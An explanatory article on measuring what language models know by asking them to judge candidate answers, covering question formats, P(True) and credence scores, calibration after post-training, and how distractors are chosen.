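# Asking a language model to check candidate answers: how to measure what it knows, and how far the results can be trusted

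## What it means to ask a model whether an answer is right

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It picks up many facts from the very large body of writing it is trained on, and researchers can test for a particular fact in two ways. They can ask an open question, such as "What is the capital of France?", or they can supply an answer and ask whether it is right, as in "Is Paris the capital of France?" A model may accept an answer that it would never have given, or give an answer and then reject it, so anyone who relies on yes-or-no replies needs some idea of how the model produces them.

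### How a model arrives at a yes

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, defines a language model in the strict sense as a function: a sequence of tokens goes in, and a probability for each possible next token comes out. A chatbot wraps this function in a loop. Software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probability of a whole string is therefore a product. For three tokens,

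p(w1, w2, w3) = p(w1) × p(w2 | w1) × p(w3 | w1, w2),

where the bar means "given".

A model produces a yes or no by the same process, with no separate component that looks the fact up. Suppose the text so far is "Is Paris the capital of France? Answer yes or no", and the model gives a probability of 0.90 to "Yes" and 0.06 to "No", with the rest spread over other tokens. The yes or no it outputs is its verdict. A tester who can see the probabilities may prefer the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. Here that is ln(0.90/0.06), or about 2.7. Zero would mean that the two answers are equally probable, and a negative number would mean that no is more probable. A model that reasons before answering writes many more tokens first, but its verdict is still a prediction based on the question and the text it has just written.

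The facts have to come from the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge is what a model can draw from those weights without consulting documents or search. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the corresponding test as whether models can "retrieve facts using only information stored in their parameters". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines factual knowledge as the ability to answer short questions correctly without external tools. Models recall popular facts well but struggle with obscure ones. *REAP* (2026), a paper on building databases of facts out of language models, treats this as an upper limit on any system of its kind.

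### One fact, three questions

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), a study of how factual knowledge develops during training, gives the example (Canada, has_capital, Ottawa). The French case could be written as (Paris, capital of, France). This notation lets a tester turn one triple into several questions by rule, or make a true statement false by changing one entry.

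| Form | Wording | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | What is the capital of France? | Paris |
| Validation question with the right candidate | Is Paris the capital of France? | Yes |
| Validation question with a distractor | Is Lyon the capital of France? | No |

The answer on show is the candidate answer. A distractor is a wrong candidate of the same kind as the right one, in this case another French city. ("Is cheese the capital of France?" would test very little.)

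Papers often call the open question a generator query and the validation question a validator query. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) use these terms in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. In their opening example, from September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" and then "False" to "7+8=15, True or False".

A model's answers can contradict its judgments of them even though the same model produces both and only the prompt differs. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes the model as a single agent in two modes. The generator, p_G(y | x), is the probability that the model produces answer y to prompt x. The validator, p_V(v = 1 | x, y), is the probability that it judges y to be valid.

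Even in a perfectly consistent model, the generator's and validator's probabilities behave differently. A generator's probabilities over all possible answers must add up to one, so the right answers have to share that total. A model that can name fifty French cities cannot give all fifty a high probability when a user asks for one. As a validator, it judges each candidate separately and can give all fifty a probability near 1. A low probability of generating an answer therefore doesn't show that the model would reject it. The paper's definition of consistency allows for this difference. It requires the validator to accept exactly the answers that are valid according to the model, and the generator to give some probability to each of those answers and none to any other.

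Psychologists similarly distinguish between recall and recognition in human memory. Recall is producing an answer to an open question, and recognition is picking out or accepting the right answer when shown it.

### From filling blanks to judging answers

Systematic testing of facts in language models goes back to 2019, when models were asked to complete sentences rather than judge answers. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called LAMA, which turns each triple into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". The paper defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap. To measure this, the researchers had the model rank about 21,000 words and checked how high the right one came. On gap sentences rewritten from ordinary questions, the largest version of BERT, a Google model, had the right word among its top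 ten in 57.1% of cases, against 63.5% for a system with supervised training for the task.

LAMA accepted only single-token answers and used one handwritten template per relation. The researchers who built it found that other templates sometimes worked better, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what the models knew. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of the early work, reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when testers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the sentence. If an irrelevant statement can change a model's answer, it is hard to say that the model knows the fact.

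In 2020, Talmor and colleagues trained models to classify factual claims as true or false. Two papers in 2021 used questions of this kind to study what they called the models' "beliefs". *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) collected a model's yes-or-no answers about animals and plants and repaired the contradictions among them. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) tested models of about 100 million parameters, very small by present standards, and found that fewer than 70% of their answers stayed the same when the question was paraphrased. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had models propose the candidate answers themselves, then measured P(True), the probability a model gives to the token "True" when asked whether a candidate is right.

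### Why testers want verdicts

Researchers ask models for verdicts in large part because verdicts are easy to score. An open question about France's capital may get "Paris", "Paris, of course" or a paragraph of history, and somebody has to decide which replies count as correct. Calderon and colleagues gave that job to a second language model, which labelled each open answer correct, incorrect, partially correct or other. Yes-or-no verdicts don't need a judge to interpret them. When Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put yes-or-no questions to five models, 99.4% of about 152,800 replies consisted only of "yes" or "no".

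Verdicts are easy to grade, but a model can get them right by guessing. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, requires names, numbers and specific terms as answers for this reason. If half the candidate answers are right, random guessing gets about half the verdicts right, but it would answer almost no open questions correctly. One verdict therefore gives much less information than one correct open answer, so testers need to ask more questions.

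Asking a model to judge candidate answers can reveal knowledge that it would not produce in response to an open question. Calderon and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and asked them to complete it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 completed 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts in response to ordinary questions. Models also had trouble with questions that reversed the direction of the source text, but they were no worse at picking the answers to these from a list than for questions in the original direction. With open questions alone, many of these failures would have looked like missing knowledge.

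Verdicts also let a tester ask about wrong answers. A reply of "Paris" doesn't show whether the model would also accept "Lyon". This matters most where sources conflict. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) needed to know which answer to a disputed question a model favoured before showing it a document that supported a different one. They counted an answer as the model's own only if the model accepted it under every wording they tried and rejected the alternatives. A single open question would not have shown whether the model rejected the alternatives.

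*LLMPEDIA* (2026) notes that tests built from a sample of questions measure "only what the experimenter thought to ask". Asking a model to check answers makes this limitation worse, because the experimenter also has to think of the answers. If a model would accept Bordeaux as the capital of France but is asked only about Paris and Lyon, its verdicts will not reveal the error.

### Belief as a pattern of answers

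Knowledge, as most people use the word, has to be true. Testers interested in a model's errors need a word that also covers false propositions, and they usually choose "belief". Hase and colleagues chose it partly because they wanted to study the beliefs *of* language models, rather than the knowledge *in* them that a human reader might extract.

A model believes a proposition, in the behavioural sense used here, if it consistently answers as if the proposition were true. Kassner and colleagues say more exactly that a system that believes eagles are birds should give the same answer to "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?" It should also get the consequences right, such as that eagles lay eggs, as far as its other knowledge and its reasoning allow.

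The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a fuller version in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, where he uses "belief*" for belief that does not imply consciousness. A model has a belief* if it consistently outputs the proposition when asked directly, often draws on it when it is relevant to something else, and rarely outputs its negation, and if this pattern remains stable unless new evidence turns up. He thinks that models come close to this for the capital of France, but he was less impressed by their answers about the periodic table. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese. It answered iron, listed the elements in order, and concluded in the same reply that it was cobalt.

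A single "yes" meets only part of Schwitzgebel's first condition. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) also infer beliefs from question answering. They concede that this method gives a narrow view and that consistency in question answering may not carry over to other settings.

Philosophers disagree about whether models really have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes inflationists, who are willing to attribute mental states to these systems, from deflationists, who are not. Shanahan urges caution but is not quite a deflationist. He ties the word "belief" to creatures that can find things out, such as whether a pot is full of water, and considers it more fitting as systems acquire cameras, tools and bodies. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, count a model's internal representation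 as belief-like only if it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it, along with desires and a measure of rationality, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such attributions predict what models do. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases from kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number per case, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as a degree of belief, was enough to predict held-out replies. It worked much less well for weaker models. These were judgements under uncertainty, so the result is little direct evidence about settled facts like capitals, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether interpretationism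 is correct. On the other side, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found lines of conversation that led every model they tested to reverse or suspend even basic commitments, although some newer models held out longer. A tester can measure how consistent a model's answers are without taking a side on these questions.

### What a yes can come from

Take a model that replies "Yes" to "Is Paris the capital of France?" The obvious explanation is that it has the fact.

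The model may instead tend to say yes whatever the candidate is. This tendency, or the opposite tendency to say no, is called answer bias. Li and colleagues point out that a model that always replies "correct" gets a perfect score if the tester only asks it to confirm its own answers. Such a model would also accept Lyon, so testers need to include distractors.

A model can also be biased toward answering "No". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, suggest that a model might answer "No" when asked whether 1+1 equals 2 because it is biased toward the word itself. The bias shrank when they offered the same two answers as options A and B, and it was strongest on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. This makes ignorance harder to detect, because a model that knows nothing about French geography could correctly reject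 Lyon, Marseille and Nice as the capital of France, and a tester would discover its ignorance only when it rejected Paris too. Sun and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which a model agrees with whatever the user appears to assert. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the prompt, so a tester has to measure it each time.

The wording of the question may also affect the reply. Braun gave models legal texts and asked about each as a neutral choice between two options (such as "Valid" or "Void"), as a plain yes-or-no question, and with "Do you agree" or "Do you disagree" in front. On the English texts, GPT-4o chose the option equivalent to "no" 1,265 times out of 3,394 under the neutral wording, and answered "no" 2,145 times when the same questions were put as yes-or-no questions. Four of the five models also gave more "no" replies to "Do you disagree", where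 "no" has the opposite meaning. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction.

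## Wording the question and scoring the reply

Since wording alone can change a model's answer from yes to no, a tester has to choose one format for the validation questions and keep to it. The format also determines what kind of score the tester can give the reply.

### Six ways to ask

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is Paris the capital of France? Answer yes or no. |
| True or false | Question: What is the capital of France? Proposed answer: Paris. Is the proposed answer (A) true or (B) false? |
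| Statement or negation | Which is correct: (A) Paris is the capital of France, or (B) Paris is not the capital of France? |
| "I don't know" allowed | Is Paris the capital of France? Answer yes, no or I don't know. |
| Reasoning first | Is Paris the capital of France? Think it through, then answer yes or no. |
| Stated percentage | How confident are you, from 0 to 100%, that Paris is the capital of France? |

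The yes-or-no question is short and works for almost any fact. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with questions such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" The models put most of their next-token probability on "yes" and "no". The main drawback of this format is answer bias, which can be a preference for the word "yes" or "no" itself.

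True-or-false questions show the candidate answer separately from the question, so the tester can paste in an answer of any length without rewriting it as a sentence. Kadavath and colleagues labelled the two options with letters, so the verdict is a single token. Single-token verdicts are harder to arrange in some languages. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) kept the English words "True" and "False" even when the instructions were in French, Japanese, Korean or Hindi. Most of the models split at least one of the translated words in these languages into several tokens, so the first token's probability would have covered only the beginning of the word.

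The tester can avoid the words yes and no by asking the model to choose between a statement and its negation. But labeling the options with letters introduces another bias. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, note that models tend to favor certain labels and positions, so the tester should ask twice, with the options swapped, and average the scores. A forced choice also hides when a model would accept both statements if asked about each separately, because it has to pick one.

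A model offered "I don't know" as an option will probably choose it too rarely. The nearest evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. Twenty worked examples in the prompt didn't help. This result may not carry over to "I don't know", which is a claim about the model's own knowledge rather than about the options. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing and is a separate reason to expect models to underuse it. If a tester offers the option, a model's choosing it is informative, but its failure to choose it is only weak evidence that it knows the answer.

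Letting the model reason first gives it a chance to work out what it can't immediately recall and to correct itself, as Claude did over the element cobalt. The verdict then tests inference as well as memory. Reasoning first also changes what the probability of "yes" means. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which concerns the particular answer it has reached. If the written reasoning ends "so the capital is Paris", the model is almost certain to say "yes" to Paris, and the probability of that "yes" is a poor guide to how easily the reasoning could have reached a different answer.

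Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage gives a graded score in one reply, without access to token probabilities. However, Müller and colleagues found that models reuse a small set of mostly high numbers. Keeling and Street (2024) add in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that the number is sampled at random, so a second run may produce a different one.

### Three scores from two probabilities

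The simplest score is P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "True" given a question q and a candidate answer a, written P("True" | q, a). In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) preferred it to stated confidence because it worked substantially better in their early experiments.

A model may also begin its reply with "true" in lower case, or with a space before the word, and each spelling is a separate token. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of four spellings of yes, and do the same for no. Writing P(yes) and P(no) for the two sums, the log-odds are again ln(P(yes) / P(no)), and the yes-no credence is

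credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Philosophers call a degree of belief a "credence." Suppose P(yes) is 0.42, P(no) is 0.18, and other tokens share the remaining 0.40. Yes is more than twice as probable as no, although its raw probability is below one half. The credence is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.18) = 0.70, and the log-odds are ln(0.42/0.18), or about 0.85.

The credence and the log-odds carry the same information, since credence = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). The log-odds are easier to read near the extremes, where credences of 0.99 and 0.999 look alike but correspond to log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) normalises its True/False score in the same way as the credence, so not all papers that report a probability of "True" report the same quantity.

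The score also depends on how different spellings of the same answer are counted. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* uses only the most probable spelling on each side. If the 0.42 in the example consists of 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.12 for "yes", while "No" alone has 0.18, this rule gives 0.30/0.48, or about 0.63. Summing the spellings gives 0.42/0.60, or 0.70.

### What dividing out the other tokens hides

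The credence would still be 0.70 if P(yes) were 0.0042 and P(no) were 0.0018, but it would then be based on only the 0.6% of replies that answer yes or no. In the rest, the model might refuse, ask what the user means, or begin an explanation. A tester should therefore report P(yes) + P(no) beside the credence, and look at the other likely tokens when the sum is low.

There is still a reason to divide out replies other than "yes" and "no". In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) observe that a model may respond to a question with a stock phrase about being an AI language model. Such a reply lowers the probability of "yes" without showing that the model doubts the proposition. They therefore reject the raw probability of assent as a measure of belief, because it would be too low for a model that tends to evade the question.

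Keeling and Street object that some of the discarded tokens express a view. If the question is whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" are relevant replies, unlike "triangle". Including them in the score is difficult because the word and its probability express confidence on two different scales. If a model gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably", it is not obvious how to combine the two into one number. Telling the model to answer only yes or no reduces this problem but also changes the question.

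### Whether the score is a degree of belief

Hofweber and colleagues use "credence" literally, to mean a degree of belief in a proposition. Because a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, they needed a way to derive credences from those probabilities. Their proposal, the Minimal Assent Connection, starts with the probability of "yes" after "Is it the case that p?" They extend this to every way of assenting, including phrases of several words, and then divide by the total probability of assenting or dissenting. In practice, they approximate this using only "yes" and "no".

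They leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p". How sure a model sounds ought to match its credence, but a tester can check this only by measuring the two separately. They also restrict the proposal to "revealed belief", meaning the belief shown in a model's answers. The proposal would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

The definition does not require a model's credences in a proposition and its negation to add up to one. Hofweber and colleagues treat adding up to one as a standard of rationality that a model may fail to meet. The philosopher James Joyce's argument for this standard uses the Brier score, which here is the sum of the squared distances between the credences and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). A model with a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p scores 0.45 if p is true and 0.65 if p is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.405 and 0.605, which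 are lower and therefore closer to the truth in both cases. Hofweber and colleagues think that the standard applies to models trained to be truthful, but not to models trained only to imitate text, since the text contradicts itself.

Keeling and Street doubt that the formula measures a model's degree of belief. Besides the problem of "probably", they note that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can get different probabilities, and nothing in the formula favors one wording over the other. They find it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Their objection about wording seems harder to answer, because a degree of belief in a proposition shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent questions someone asks. A tester can still use the number without settling this, if it predicts which candidates are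 right.

### Estimating the score by repeated sampling

Some providers show only the text of a reply. The tester can then ask the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count. With k yeses in n yes-or-no replies, the estimated yes-rate is k/n, and its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the yes-rate. For 14 yeses in 20 replies this is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10. A 95% interval runs roughly from 0.5 to 0.9, so twenty samples can't reliably distinguish a model that leans towards yes from one that is undecided. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

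Refusals raise the standard error because they leave fewer replies to count. In the example above, only 60% of the probability lay on yes and no, so about 12 of 20 replies would count and the standard error would rise to 0.13. A model with a true yes-rate of 0.86 would answer yes twenty times in a row about 5% of the time, so the formula understates the uncertainty when it gives such a run an error of zero.

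The measured credence also depends on the sampling settings. Temperature, T, divides the model's raw token scores before they are converted to probabilities, so it divides the log-odds too. The example's credence is 0.70 at T = 1, but it would be 0.84 at T = 0.5 and 0.60 at T = 2. Another setting, top-p, discards all but the most probable tokens. If top-p is 0.4 and "yes" has a probability of 0.42, "yes" could be the only token left, and every reply would then be yes. Keeling and Street suggest setting both to 1, which leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged.

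### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, examined whether a model's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the candidates are correct. For example, about 80% of the candidates that score 0.8 should be correct. The team studied base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Base models have learned only to predict text.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* first tested true-or-false questions on answers from BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks. For each multiple-choice question, it asked separately whether the right answer and one random wrong answer were true. The largest model's probabilities were well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where the model was overconfident.

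Next they had the models judge their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, sentence completion, mathematical word problems and programming tasks, which was harder. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly lay close to 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers overall. The examples helped calibration more than they helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty judging its own errors because they lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models.

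Scores improved further when the prompt showed several of the model's own samples. One prompt about the third president of the United States, for example, listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington as "brainstormed ideas", followed by a question about whether Monroe was right. Showing five samples helped considerably with short answers and less with long ones. Testers should be careful with this method, because the list shows the model rival answers and which of them it produces most often.

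In a separate experiment, Kadavath and colleagues gave the model a question without a candidate answer and had it estimate the probability that it could answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an extra output added, to predict the share that were right. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model could answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen one it couldn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The largest model reached 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on mathematical word problems, which this training had not included.

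P(IK) does not simply measure how hard a question is for anyone, but it depends only slightly on which model is answering. This showed in a comparison of two models trained on different data. On questions that only the first model could answer, its average P(IK) was 0.46 and the second model's was 0.41. On questions that only the second could answer, the first model's average was 0.41 and the second's was 0.48.

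In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) later tried a version without training. They asked each model whether it could answer a question accurately, then divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For a model with 3.8 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.65 on trivia and 0.53 on mathematical word problems. Asking a model whether it can answer a question is evidently no substitute for asking it to check a candidate answer.

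### Calibration after chat and reasoning training

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training usually includes examples of good replies and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a high reward. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined one such model and found its calibration very poor. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it on three tests. This divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a credence of 0.99 (log-odds of 5) becomes 0.88 (log-odds of 2).

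More recent work shows how large the damage can be. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, and asked for the model's confidence in every option in turn. Their measure was expected calibration error, which sorts the scores into ten bands and averages the gap between mean score and share correct, weighting each band by its size. These are the averages over the six models:

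| Version of the model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Confidence in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Post-trained, plain text prompt | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

On average, post-training caused most of the increase in error, and the chat format added a little. The error varied widely between models. In the chat format, the error of P(True) was 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.65 for the smallest Gemma 3.

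A model's scores can have a low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. One option in four was correct, so a model that gave every candidate 0.25 would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score (here the mean squared distance from the truth) of 0.1875. The base version of the smallest Gemma had a calibration error of only 0.02, but its Brier score was 0.188, so its scores were almost no more informative than a constant 0.25. The base version of the largest Llama had a similar calibration error but a Brier score of 0.099, so its scores did separate right answers from wrong ones. Testers need to report a measure of separation, such as AUROC, as well as calibration.

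Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears as their own. Moving the same candidate from the assistant's message to the user's lowered P(True) by 0.16 on average and its calibration error by 0.10. The user's message is therefore the better place for a candidate, as long as the wording doesn't suggest that the user believes it.

P(True) was better calibrated than stated percentages in all six post-trained models, but this ranking doesn't always hold. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions, with each model judging its own answers. Stated confidence had the lower error in 13 of the 15 comparisons, though in one of the 13 the difference was very small. The error of P(True) ranged from 0.19 to 0.57. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation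 for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports that P(True) barely separated right from wrong answers to questions about tables, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 across three models. Gemini's AUROC was 0.51 with P(True) and 0.81 with stated confidence.

Phalod found that the value of a self-check depends on the task as well as the model. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, asking whether its chosen answer was right gave an AUROC of 0.89 on hard school science questions, compared with 0.56 for a score based on the probability of the answer text. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the figures were 0.67 and 0.59. TinyLlama, a much smaller model, scored 0.36 on the misconceptions, which is worse than guessing. A model that has learned a misconception is unlikely to recognize the error when it checks its own answer.

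Post-training does not always make calibration worse. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), three of eight post-trained models were better calibrated than their base versions, though the measure of confidence was approximate and the task was sorting users' requests.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why base models are often calibrated. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to one answer on each of a set of questions, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would improve its predictions of text, and because this adjustment is easy, training will probably make it. Reinforcement learning optimizes a different objective, so it need not keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy. The researchers measured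 confidence by sampling answers to open questions and grouping them by meaning, and found that only base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated.

Their theory also predicts worse calibration when a model reasons first, because the model can't predict which answer it will reach. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that longer reasoning could raise small models' confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives evidence that a common kind of reinforcement learning on checkable problems also degrades calibration. But reasoning models differed when Müller and colleagues had them choose an option letter. gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one answer early in their reasoning and gave it nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and were calibrated about as well as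 base models, or better.

For long, reasoned answers, Müller and colleagues compared P(True), stated confidence, a score built from token probabilities, and agreement among ten samples. Only agreement was well calibrated. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports similar results for models that take images as well as text. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of token probabilities, but it improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons. Nakkiran and colleagues also sampled repeatedly, but they found that reasoning broke calibration. The studies used different tasks and grouped answers differently, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

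Almost all of these measurements come from open-weight models much smaller than the leading ones, so a tester can't apply their figures to a new model. The tester can instead start by scoring the new model on some facts with known answers. Tan and colleagues used labelled examples to fit a single temperature for each model and set of questions, which brought the calibration error of answer probabilities below 0.1 in 12 of 15 cases. A temperature rescales the log-odds without changing their order, so it can't fix a score that ranks wrong candidates above right ones.

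## Choosing the candidate answers

The result depends on which candidates the model judges, however carefully the tester scores its replies. A model could reject "Banana" as the capital of France knowing only that capitals are cities. Rejecting "London" requires knowing that London is in another country, and rejecting "Lyon" requires knowing something close to the fact that Paris is the capital.

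### Where candidates come from

The right candidate usually comes from a dataset. Many datasets draw on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, and use the object of the triple (here, Paris) as the reference answer.

The simplest way to get a distractor is to swap in another object of the same type. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) does this, and counts a model as knowing a fact if it gives the true sentence a higher probability than the false ones. But distractors picked at random tend to be easy to rule out. Gekhman and colleagues note that if the question is whom someone married, the pool is about 8.2 billion people, most of them clearly wrong.

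Another language model can write more plausible distractors. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write three for each question, matched to the right answer in type and theme. People can also judge in advance which distractors will be hard. Human question writers for *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, marked the distractors they considered strongest, most of which came from language models. The tested models gave the marked distractors a higher probability than the right answer about two-thirds of the time.

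Finally, the tester can ask the model under test the open question many times and keep its wrong answers, which are errors the model really makes. But this takes a lot of computing, and somebody has to label the answers. If the model never produces the right answer, the tester also has to add it by hand.

According to *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), exam designers have a rule of thumb that a useful distractor should attract at least a small share of examinees, often put at around 5%, except on very easy questions that more than 90% answer correctly. By the same reasoning, a distractor that every model rejects adds very little to a test.

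### How much the choice matters

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compared several kinds of candidate answer on the same 1,929 trivia questions. For each question, they showed Gemma 3 27B its own earlier answer and three wrong answers written by GPT-4o. The prompt called all of them "the candidate's answer" and did not identify the model's own.

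| Wrong candidate | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| The model's own wrong answer | 59% |
| A plausible answer close to the right one | 31% |
| An answer on the right topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| An answer from an unrelated field | 2% |

The model accepted at least 97% of right candidates throughout. A tester could have reported that it accepts almost no wrong answers or most of them, depending on which distractors were used.

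However, the 59% is not directly comparable with the other figures, because a model's own wrong answers come only from questions it failed, whereas GPT-4o's distractors appeared on every question. Gemma had answered 75.5% of a larger set correctly. If that share also holds here, Gemma would produce the 31% by accepting plausible distractors 59% of the time on questions it had failed and 22% of the time on the rest. Its own errors would then be no harder to reject than GPT-4o's. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to compare candidates on the failed questions alone.

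*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect, using questions about medical images. It compares how often six models accepted their own wrong answers and those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. At those ratios, a model that accepts 31% of other models' errors, for example, would accept between 51% and 79% of its own. Neither adjustment accounts for whether the judge can answer the question itself, so part of the effect may still come from the questions.

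A stronger model's errors can also be very hard to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at finding errors in its own solutions, and GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, could not identify the other two models' errors.

Testing every model with errors collected from one would take less work than collecting errors from each, but it isn't clear how many errors models share. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Most of the tests in that analysis were multiple-choice, which inflates agreement because two models picking among three wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) looked at errors that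 a model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. To find one model's settled misconceptions, a tester should therefore sample from that model.

### Spellings, several right answers and dates

Every candidate also needs a correct label. If the tester labels a right answer as wrong, a model that accepts it will appear to have made an error. Even distractors written to be wrong are sometimes correct. When Kumaran and colleagues graded distractors written by GPT-4o, they counted up to 8% of one kind as correct.

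Different ways of writing the same answer cause many labelling errors. A program that looks for exactly "Paris" will mark "the city of Paris" wrong. Gekhman and colleagues measured this problem by labelling 1,080 answers by hand. Across four kinds of question, exact matching found only 19–40% of the right answers. A language model acting as judge, with step-by-step instructions, found nearly all of them, and 91–100% of the answers it labelled correct were correct. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only the name used for the subject of a question and found that models often gave a different answer, especially when the new name was an abbreviation such as "NYT" for *The New York Times*. It is safest to use full names in the main test and try abbreviations separately.

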